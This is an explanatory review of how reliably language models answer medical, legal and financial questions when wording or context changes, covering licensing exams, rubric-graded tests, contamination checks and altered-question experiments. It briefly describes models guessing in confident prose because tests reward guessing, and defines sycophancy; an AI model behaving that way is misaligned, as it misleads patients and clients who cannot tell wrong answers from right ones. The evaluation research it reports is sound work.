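# How reliably large language models perform as experts when the context changes, in medicine, law and finance

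## What it means for expert performance to be reliable

A large language model (a "model" from here on) is a computer program that developers train on text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and act on requests. ChatGPT and similar products run on such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, says that the leading models pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. It also says that models can produce inconsistent outputs from identical or similar inputs, and it describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. This gap matters to patients, litigants and investors because their cases will rarely be worded like exam questions. A good exam score helps them only if the model still performs well when the wording, the order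 of the facts or the setting changes.

### How a model produces an answer

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model generates a diagnosis or a legal opinion the same way, with each token depending on all the text before it.

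Because of the random draw, a model can give different answers to the same question. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers can alter the output even at a temperature of zero. Every token of the input also affects the probabilities, so a synonym or an irrelevant remark can change the answer, just as a symptom can. A model may learn in training which details to disregard, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

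Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns language and much of its knowledge from enormous amounts of text. It then trains on examples of instructions with good responses, so that it learns to answer instead of just continuing the text, and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so that its answers become more like those people prefer. Many models also practise on problems with checkable answers. This helps to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools over several steps, such as looking up a booking and then issuing a refund.

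Models are trained on text that includes case reports, judgments and analysts' notes, so they pick up the style of these documents. In a person, that style is decent evidence of expertise, because someone who writes like a cardiologist has usually spent years becoming one. A model learns the style by predicting text and can produce it whether or not the content is right. The way models are tested may make this worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. They argue that developers who optimise for test scores therefore end up with models that guess in confident prose.

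*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a model's answer shows that the answer is wrong. The study put 142 factual questions, some of them from clinical and legal test sets, to five open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can run them. Each question was asked once in full and once with a key reference missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of the incomplete cases and answered the rest, nearly always without mentioning that anything was missing. Over both versions, 75% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by how sure each one sounded would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared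 with 50% by chance. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and these figures do not measure the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Expert performance, judged by results

A fluent answer may rest on sound reasoning, but its fluency is not enough to show this. One way to check is to read the steps that a reasoning model writes out, but this helps only if those steps produced the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness and test separately. More often, researchers look at the model's results.

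In this approach, expert performance means answers or work that qualified practitioners would judge correct and adequate for the task. A reply that names the right drug is inadequate if it leaves out an interaction that makes the drug dangerous for the patient. The definition leaves open whether a model understands medicine in any deeper sense. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language software, borrowing it from software engineering, where testers often check what a program returns for a given input without looking inside it. Outsiders can use it to test commercial models whose internals the companies keep secret, but they learn only about the inputs they try.

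Evaluators usually use a static benchmark, a fixed and mostly public set of questions with an answer key or scoring guide. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, and a high score may then partly reflect memory. Even an uncontaminated benchmark normally includes each question only once, in one wording.

### Three tests that people confuse

Claims that a model is "stable" are hard to assess without knowing what, if anything, the testers changed. Testers can rerun a case with identical text, make an irrelevant change that should leave the correct answer the same, or make a relevant change that should alter it.

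| Field | Same input again | Irrelevant change: the answer should stay | Relevant change: the answer should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The same description of a breathless patient, five times over | "Dyspnea" replaces "shortness of breath" | The patient's oxygen level is now dangerously low |
| Law | The same account of a fight, five times over | The defendant is a woman instead of a man | The defendant struck in self-defence |
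| Finance | The same company filing and the same question about its solvency, five times over | The user mentions a job in banking; the filing is unchanged | The filing now shows a large loan due next month and no cash to repay it |

The synonym example comes from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026). The fixed filing with a changing user follows the design of *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026). The legal row draws on *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which sorts alterations of criminal cases into "should-change" and "should-not-change". The distinction is older than today's models. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether programs that label text as positive or negative gave the same label when one place name replaced another, and Google's commercial product failed about a fifth of the time.

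Testing reliability requires relevant changes, meaning those that should alter the answer, because a model can score perfectly on irrelevant changes by ignoring the case. A triage model that replied "not urgent" to everyone would give the same answer whenever a case was rerun or reworded. If 95 of every 100 patients were not urgent, it would also be 95% accurate. Its failure would show only when the facts were changed so that a patient was having a heart attack, and the reply was still "not urgent". *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same warning about moral questions, where a model that returned boilerplate would look perfectly invariant.

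Some real systems often keep the same verdict even when a relevant detail changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), seven models graded texts before and after small edits. Some edits were irrelevant to the verdict, while others should have changed it, for instance by removing a condition from a claim or widening the population it covers. The models kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of the relevant ones. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, missed more than 40% of the relevant edits. Grading is a narrower task than diagnosing or advising, but a study that tested only irrelevant edits would have rated these models as highly reliable.

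The opposite fault is a model that changes its answer whenever anything changes. It would do well on a relevant-change test that checks only whether the answer changed. Chen and colleagues correctly define the goal as reaching the new correct verdict, but one of their measures, "change alignment", counts any change in the answer. They also score whether the chosen statute is correct. This second check is needed because change alignment would count a switch from homicide to theft when a killing becomes negligent instead of intentional.

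Testing reliability also requires someone to decide which details are relevant. Sex, for example, should make no difference to a defendant's guilt but often should to a patient's diagnosis, because some conditions are more common in women or in men. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) relied on clinicians to judge relevance. For 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite, a change of tone altered the clinicians' own majority verdict. The researchers excluded those cases because the change couldn't be treated as irrelevant. The models' accuracy still dropped on the remaining cases, in one instance from 78.5% to 67.1% when the text used colourful language.

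Whether an answer counts as reliable also depends on the task. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers replaced the treatment named in a question and in its supporting evidence with something else, in some versions a toxic substance, and the models' answers hardly changed. A model told to report what the supplied evidence supports has arguably done its job, but a doctor would stop and question the evidence. Testers have to decide which behaviour they want before they can mark the answer.

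Knowing which facts determine an answer seems to be a separate skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a clinical study unrelated to the 2020 paper of the same name, asked six models to make a small, medically plausible change to a case so that a specified alternative became the correct answer. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. Most often, the change was plausible but left the correct answer the same.

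The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the input does. A framing effect is a change of answer caused by presenting the same facts differently, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. To show either one, a tester needs a paraphrase baseline, which is the flip rate under neutral rewording. If loaded questions flip 17% of answers and neutral rewordings flip 15%, the loaded wording accounts for very few of the flips.

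### Ten cases in four wordings

Suppose a tester puts ten cases to a model, each in four wordings, and 36 of the 40 answers are right. Mean accuracy, the share of all individual answers that are correct, is 90%. Strict accuracy is the share of cases in which every version gets a correct answer, and the 36 right answers do not fix it:

- If the four errors fall in four different cases, six cases are right throughout. Strict accuracy is 60%.
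- If all four fall in one case, nine cases are right throughout. Strict accuracy is 90%.

With scattered errors, four people in ten have a case where an unlucky phrasing brings a wrong answer. When the errors all fall in one case, only one person in ten gets wrong answers, but rephrasing the question doesn't help. Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures on a fixed set of tasks, because developers can find those tasks and build guardrails around them. This reasoning applies to someone with an answer key, which users don't have. For them, scattered errors have one advantage, because asking again in other words may reveal a contradiction. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) singles out consistent but incorrect answers as the ones that no agreement-based check can detect.

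Strict accuracy also depends on how many versions of each case are tested. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, a model would get about 66% of cases right in all of four versions and about 35% in all of ten. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) turns each legal, medical or financial case into about sixty yes-or-no questions, and finds that a model can have strong average accuracy but almost no robustness across versions. With sixty versions, a model that was right 90% of the time and erred at random would get fewer than one case in 500 entirely right. A strict score near zero therefore shows that nearly every case has at least one wrong answer, not that the typical answer is bad. Strict scores from studies with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

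### What an average can hide

Robustness is how well performance holds up when the input or setting changes. Consistency is whether repeating the same task unchanged gives the same result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests and denies it on the other two. An agent that always handles the same 60% of requests correctly would also have a 60% success rate, but an airline could plan around its failures.

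A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Even then, its confidence may not show users which answers to double-check. A model that is right nine times in ten and attaches "90% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on only one of their two sets of tasks.

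A model's average score can stay about the same even when rewording changes many of its individual answers. In *FinForesight* (2026), a test of financial forecasting with two models from 2025, rewording materially changed between 17% and 24% of individual predictions but barely shifted the average score. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides changed 8–23% of their answers when the questions were paraphrased. Their accuracy showed no detectable loss, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *FinForesight* treats its steady score as a good sign. That may be true for a fund that acts on thousands of forecasts, but a client who acts on a single forecast might have received a different one if the wording had been different.

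Averages also count every error equally. Two triage models that each get 990 of 1,000 patients right both score 99%, even if one sends ten people with colds to a clinic they did not need and the other sends ten people with heart attacks home. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be benign and some to be catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a high average.

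How much error is tolerable depends on who acts on the answer. According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output is the final action. The reviewer still has to spot the failures, and in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the wording of an answer was very little help in doing so.

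## What examinations and expert-graded tests show

The best evidence that models perform at an expert level comes from tests that professionals take or grade. Some are multiple-choice examinations. In others, experts write a scoring guide for open-ended answers or compare a model's work with another professional's.

### Examinations with an answer key

MedQA, a standard medical test, uses four-option questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each describes a patient and asks for an answer such as a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. A program checks the letter the model picks against the answer key, and the score is the share that match. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on the 1,273 test questions in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place at 94.7%. The pass mark for people is about 60%, human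 experts score 87%, and the best model of 2022 scored 60.2%. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the same two models scored 83.8%, below the experts' 90%.

Models pass finance exams too. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models mock exams for all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Most of the models passed all three, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level.

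The best-known result in law is GPT-4's score of 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023). That is enough to pass in every US jurisdiction that uses the exam, and OpenAI put it near the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced that percentile to a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it. Compared only with people who passed, GPT-4 ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and about the 15th on the essays.

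LegalBench (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) covers more of a lawyer's work, with 162 tasks such as recognising hearsay and interpreting contract clauses. An average over so many tasks is a poor guide to performance on any one of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on two kinds of task that LegalBench also contains. The models agreed with the experts on 84–87% of contract clauses, but on only 43–47% of passages from court decisions, where the task was to identify the function each passage serves.

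A model can choose the correct option by working through the case, eliminating implausible options or remembering the question, and its score doesn't show which it did. To see how much the options contribute, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them and had another model judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. Over three question sets, the average score for twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models built specifically for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points.

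Some of that fall comes from questions that don't work without their options. One asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar. Without the options, many true statements would answer it, but only one matches the key. The 31-point drop therefore probably overstates how much the models rely on the options, but badly posed questions probably don't explain all of it.

The answer keys also contain mistakes. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions in the full study, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the 107, and it classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65. A model could get full marks only by repeating the key's errors, and a half-point lead at the top of the table is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

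### Scoring guides and expert judges

Newer tests grade open-ended answers, because patients and clients do not ask multiple-choice questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of health conversations, and physicians wrote criteria specific to each one. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the criteria cover qualities including accuracy, safety, communication and completeness. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. A grader model marks each criterion as met or not met. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of all the positive points. The final score is the average over conversations.

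Suppose a user describes chest pain. Under the guide, a reply earns 10 points for sending the user to emergency care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and loses 5 for recommending a supplement. A reply that sends the user to emergency care and recommends the supplement scores 5 out of 15, or 33%. A reply that only asks how long the pain has lasted gets the same score, even though it could lead to the user's death.

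On HealthBench Professional, a harder test of 525 conversations aimed at clinicians' work, models now outscore doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 43.7 for answers that physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access, and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 2026 scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI adjusted these newer scores for the length of the answers, so comparing them with the physicians' 43.7 is valid only if the physicians' answers were adjusted in the same way. OpenAI also built the test, ran it and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. A short, correct answer loses points for everything in the grading guide that it leaves out, so a score of 43.7 does not mean that the physicians were wrong more than half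 the time.

The marks are uncertain because doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Researchers measure agreement with a score called macro F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met" and equals 1 when two markers always agree. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians against one another and 0.698 for a model grader against physicians. The model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but both scores are well below 1. The choice of grader can also change the result. In *MeditronFO*, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning effort scored higher with the paper's own grader than OpenAI had reported for the same model at its highest effort. The paper attributes the difference to the grader and does not compare its scores with published ones.

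Agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee agreement on whole cases either. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a similar medical test, the grader reached a macro F1 of 0.76 on single criteria, but its scores for whole cases had a correlation of only 0.54 with the physicians' scores. One possible cause, discussed in *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), is that a single criterion may bundle several demands. A reply that meets four demands out of five gets nothing if the criterion requires "all of the following", while a reply that meets only one gets full credit if it requires "at least one".

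In law and finance, PRBench (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach. Its 1,100 tasks and their criteria come from 182 professionals, and in late 2025 the best models scored only 37% on the hard legal tasks and 39% on the hard financial ones. The much higher score of 97.6% on a CFA paper makes more sense given that each exam question has one right letter, while PRBench's criteria require the full analysis that a client would pay for.

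GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) scores models mainly by comparing their work with people's, rather than with a marking guide. Experienced professionals judge which of two pieces of work on the same task is better, one by a model and one by a person in the occupation, without knowing which is which. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. In the original study, the best model won or tied just under half the time. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the time. These preferences do not show whether the winning work was good enough to use, or how bad the losing work was.

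### Models against physicians on real cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the most thorough comparison with doctors. It mainly tested o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, while physicians using conventional resources had scored 34%.

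The last experiment used 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The full o1 model and two attending physicians each gave a diagnosis from the written record at three points. Two other physicians then scored the answers and could rarely tell which came from a machine. The table shows how often the answers contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
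|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record held the least information. This is strong evidence, and it probably understates what current models would do, since the model tested is two years old. But the task was narrow. Everyone worked from text, without seeing or hearing the patient. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. As Brodeur and colleagues point out, emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment now and where to send them than about naming the disease. On the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, o1-preview did not do significantly better than physicians or than the older GPT-4. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language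 model on the reasoning tasks*, and the published title omits the word "superhuman".

### Counting harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models give dangerous advice, which can happen even when the diagnosis is right. The team has since updated the test with 2026 models. It starts from 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists. Each case also has ten variants, whose results are discussed with the experiments on altered questions.

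For these cases the researchers assembled 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the worse the potential harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. In the main score, a severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one, so one or two trivial successes cannot offset a dangerous mistake.

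In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, with preventive medication and a slower infusion.

Twenty language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reader checking an answer for mistakes would tend to miss because everything the answer does say may be correct.

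Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, but the rate for the worst model was 24.6%, only about a third lower.

The omission figure needs care because the automatic grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the referring doctor. The rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of injury in real care. Doctors are also an imperfect standard of comparison. In a trial with 101 generalist physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but still scored below the leading models working alone.

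### Has the model seen the questions before?

MedQA has been on the internet for years, and companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders who suspect contamination have to look for indirect evidence. One method is to compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues did this with the journal cases and found accuracy of 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

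In a more direct test, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the question. The strongest models reproduced about a quarter of the questions closely enough that a judge model classified them as matches. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on the questions a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on those it couldn't. The average over all of these questions was 82.3%, so dropping every reconstructed question would lower it by only 1.3 percentage points.

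So familiarity seems to explain only a small part of the scores. But the method can err in both directions, because a model may use distinctive options to infer a question it hasn't seen, or be unable to write out one it has seen. Questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to reconstruct, which would produce the same gap without any memorising.

Test builders can also keep questions secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. To learn how seeing cases beforehand would affect scores, they gave two models the public ones. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main comparison showed this pattern.

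A third approach is to write new questions whenever they are needed. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes MedEvalArena, in which six leading models from late 2025 wrote difficult board-style questions and then judged them. A question qualified only if at least four models rated it logically sound and at least four rated it medically acceptable. Each model contributed 50 qualifying questions, and all six took the resulting 300-question exam. A search found no exact or near matches between these questions and those in public test sets.

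The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, close to their scores on older exams, which is further evidence that they are not relying mainly on memory. But the same models had also selected the questions. A question was dropped if most of them rejected its answer key, which raises scores, and an error that most of them share would become part of the key. Five board-certified physicians answered a sample of 90 questions and got 85.6% right. The six models together got 94.4%, under a generous rule that counted a question as correct if any three models got it right. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to detect a gap of less than about 14 points.

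### What the scores measure

Even a clean test with a perfect answer key may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what people take it to measure. A test of "medical reasoning" has construct validity if doing well requires medical reasoning and not, say, skill at eliminating options. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure a quality whose definition was vague or disputed, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

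Medical exams test a fairly well-defined skill, which is choosing the best answer when someone has already collected the relevant facts and written them up. Problems arise when people treat a score on these exams as a measure of the ability to practise medicine. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open models in *OpenMedEval*. DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 97% on US licensing questions and averaged 81.8% over 93 sets of questions, nearly all in Chinese and many from exams for senior specialists. Bi and colleagues take such results as evidence of knowledge and structured reasoning, and say that any use with patients would need its own clinical trials.

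Static tests with an answer key are still useful, partly because they are cheap. Running twelve models on all 3,076 of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions cost $60.60 in total, while the NOHARM test needed 12,747 ratings from practising physicians before it could score anything. Static tests also allow comparison over time, because MedQA answers from 2022 and 2026 are marked against the same key, and no change of grader can shift the results. Flaws in the keys affect rankings less than absolute scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 doubtful questions, the order of the twelve models stayed the same. A hospital can also use a low score to rule out a model without paying for a trial, as with Llama 3.1 8B, which got 67.5% on MedQA.

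Testers also need a known answer to see whether a change of wording or setting makes a model go wrong, so many experiments on altered medical questions start from MedQA or HealthBench.

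## Experiments that alter medical questions

Testers can check whether a model works through a medical case or matches its wording to a familiar answer by changing the question so that the familiar answer is wrong. Altered questions also give them a way to compare models whose ordinary scores are nearly the same. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by a testing company, no longer adds new models because scores have saturated. In April 2026 the top three models all scored between 96.3% and 96.6%.

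### Removing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In their example, the correct option had been "Reassurance", so someone who knows that the patient needs only reassurance should now reject the remaining options and choose "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this new option was correct in each altered question, and the test used 68 of the questions.

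Six models were told to reason step by step on both versions, and all six did worse on the altered one. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini. The other four models' scores fell by between 26 and 38 percentage points, with the largest drop for Llama-3.3-70B, from 80.9% to 42.6%.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine hasn't changed, but the altered version sets a different task. In the original, a model only needs to judge which option is best, whereas in the altered version it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, and exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. Of the 100 questions, 32 did not make it into the test, which suggests that "none of these" is often debatable even to a clinician. Exam takers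 also learn that "none of the above" is seldom the answer, and a model trained on exam questions may have learned this too.

No physicians took the test, so nobody knows how many points a doctor would lose. The study also didn't check whether the phrase "None of the other answers" lowers accuracy by itself, which it could have done by substituting the phrase for a wrong option. The size of the drops is therefore weak evidence that models don't reason. The differences between the models are more informative, since all six faced the same harder task. But the study included only two reasoning models and 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

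### Familiar clues that mislead

In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, a problem reminds someone of a method that has worked before, and they stick with it even though it doesn't fit. Language models could be especially prone to this because they learn by predicting what usually comes next.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, to provoke the effect. Some questions contain a strong clue to a common diagnosis and a fact that rules it out. Others give a test result near a familiar treatment threshold and a reason the threshold does not apply to this patient. Others give too little information to act on, so the right choice is to ask for more. Asking for more information is an option in 53 of the questions, but it is not always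 the correct answer.

One question describes a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting, but has no brain and so cannot have a brain bleed. Medical writing often mentions anticoagulants and brain bleeds together. GPT-4o reasoned that the patient's abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) pointed to a possible haemorrhage. But an abnormal EEG is expected in a patient with no brain, so it was no evidence of bleeding. According to Kim and colleagues, the right step was to ask about the patient's history, because the lethargy described in the question might have been there for years. A minor objection is that bleeding inside the skull can also start outside the brain tissue, so a cautious doctor might still want to rule it out. In a question about an amputated limb, o1 made a less excusable mistake by proposing to measure blood pressure on the forehead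 with a special cuff that does not exist.

Five physicians answered 66% of the questions correctly on average. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. Several others scored near or below chance. The models also tended to repeat their mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran each question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days, and even the best models gave consistent answers far more often than correct ones.

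A score of 66% is low for questions that a panel had approved as fair to a new medical graduate. At least three of the five physicians chose a wrong option on 20 of the 100 questions, so the answer key may be wrong. Kim and colleagues reply that flawed questions should make a model's answers inconsistent, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20 and consistently wrong on eight. This is a reasonable argument that the questions aren't ambiguous, but it doesn't rule out errors in the key, because a model that always gave the right answer to a wrongly keyed question would be marked consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues inspected the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed and found no systematic flaw.

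The questions were written to exploit a suspected weakness of models, not of doctors, so the 14-point gap between the physicians and the best model is not an estimate of any gap in ordinary practice. The models also date from around the end of 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of the same effect on models from 2025. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a patient's account of an illness. The second keeps most of the account but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from its closest rival. This is a relevant change because the rival becomes the correct diagnosis.

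| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis, among originals it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

Out of every 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed the original patient correctly in 543. When the decisive findings changed, it kept the old diagnosis in about 282 of those pairs, switched to the correct new one in 158, and gave a third diagnosis in the other 103.

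If GPT-5 can't tell the true disease from its closest rival, that would explain these results at least as well as fixation on its first idea, which is Chen and colleagues' interpretation. They started from a public collection of patient records that lists a probability for each candidate disease, and kept only records in which the probabilities of those two diseases were within half a percentage point of each other. A model that narrowed every case down to the two diseases and then guessed would get about half of the originals right and give the old diagnosis for about half of the altered cases. GPT-5's figures are close to both. A fixated model would keep the old diagnosis nearly every time.

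The difference hardly matters to a patient, because in both cases the finding that should have settled the diagnosis usually didn't settle it. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% as medically sound, so bad editing probably explains little of the failure. Lack of medical knowledge may not fully explain it either. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. It seems that models can often confirm a suggested diagnosis but fail to reach it unprompted. No doctors took this test, so there is no human score for comparison.

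### Withholding the image

If a question refers to a scan or a photograph, a tester can leave the image out and see whether the model still answers correctly. A high score without the image would mean the model is getting the answer from somewhere else.

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models answered under various settings, and the best result was 94.8%. The exams took place after the models were released, so the models can hardly have memorised them.

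Accuracy was lower on questions with an image, and much lower when the model didn't receive the image. The study found that the odds of a right answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) were about a third as high with the image supplied, and about a ninth as high with it withheld, as on questions that had no image. For a model that gets 95% of the text-only questions right, that would mean roughly 86% with the image and 68% without.

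The images mattered to these models, but the models could apparently answer many of the questions without them. Exam writers often describe in words what a picture shows, and a doctor could answer such a question without the picture too, so this is not necessarily a fault in the models. But it makes the exam a poor test of whether a model can read scans.

García-Hidalgo also checked whether superficial features of the questions could reveal the answers. A program using only these features got 34.4% right, about the same as always choosing the longest option. Such clues can't explain scores above 90%. The questions that people found hard were only moderately likely to be hard for the models too (correlation 0.40). This is a reason to distrust guesses about how doctors would do on an altered test that only models have taken.

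### Software that searches for a failure

In the experiments described so far, a person chose an alteration and applied it to every question. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) used software to choose the alterations for each question separately, to try to make the model fail. They call the method DAS, for "dynamic, automatic and systematic".

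The audit began with ordinary MedQA questions, on which sixteen models had a median score of 86%. The researchers then changed one line of the instructions to tell the models that more than one option could be correct, and the median fell to 80%. Four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) stayed above 90%, while Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-3 and MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, lost more than 35%. The researchers kept the changed instructions for the rest of the audit.

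For each model, the researchers drew 100 questions that it had answered correctly. A controlling program then altered each question for up to five rounds, using six kinds of change. These included reversing what the question asked, adding wrong options, and inserting distracting or misleading text or a physically impossible detail. After each reply, the program used the whole exchange to choose the next change. It counted the question as failed as soon as the model gave a wrong answer.

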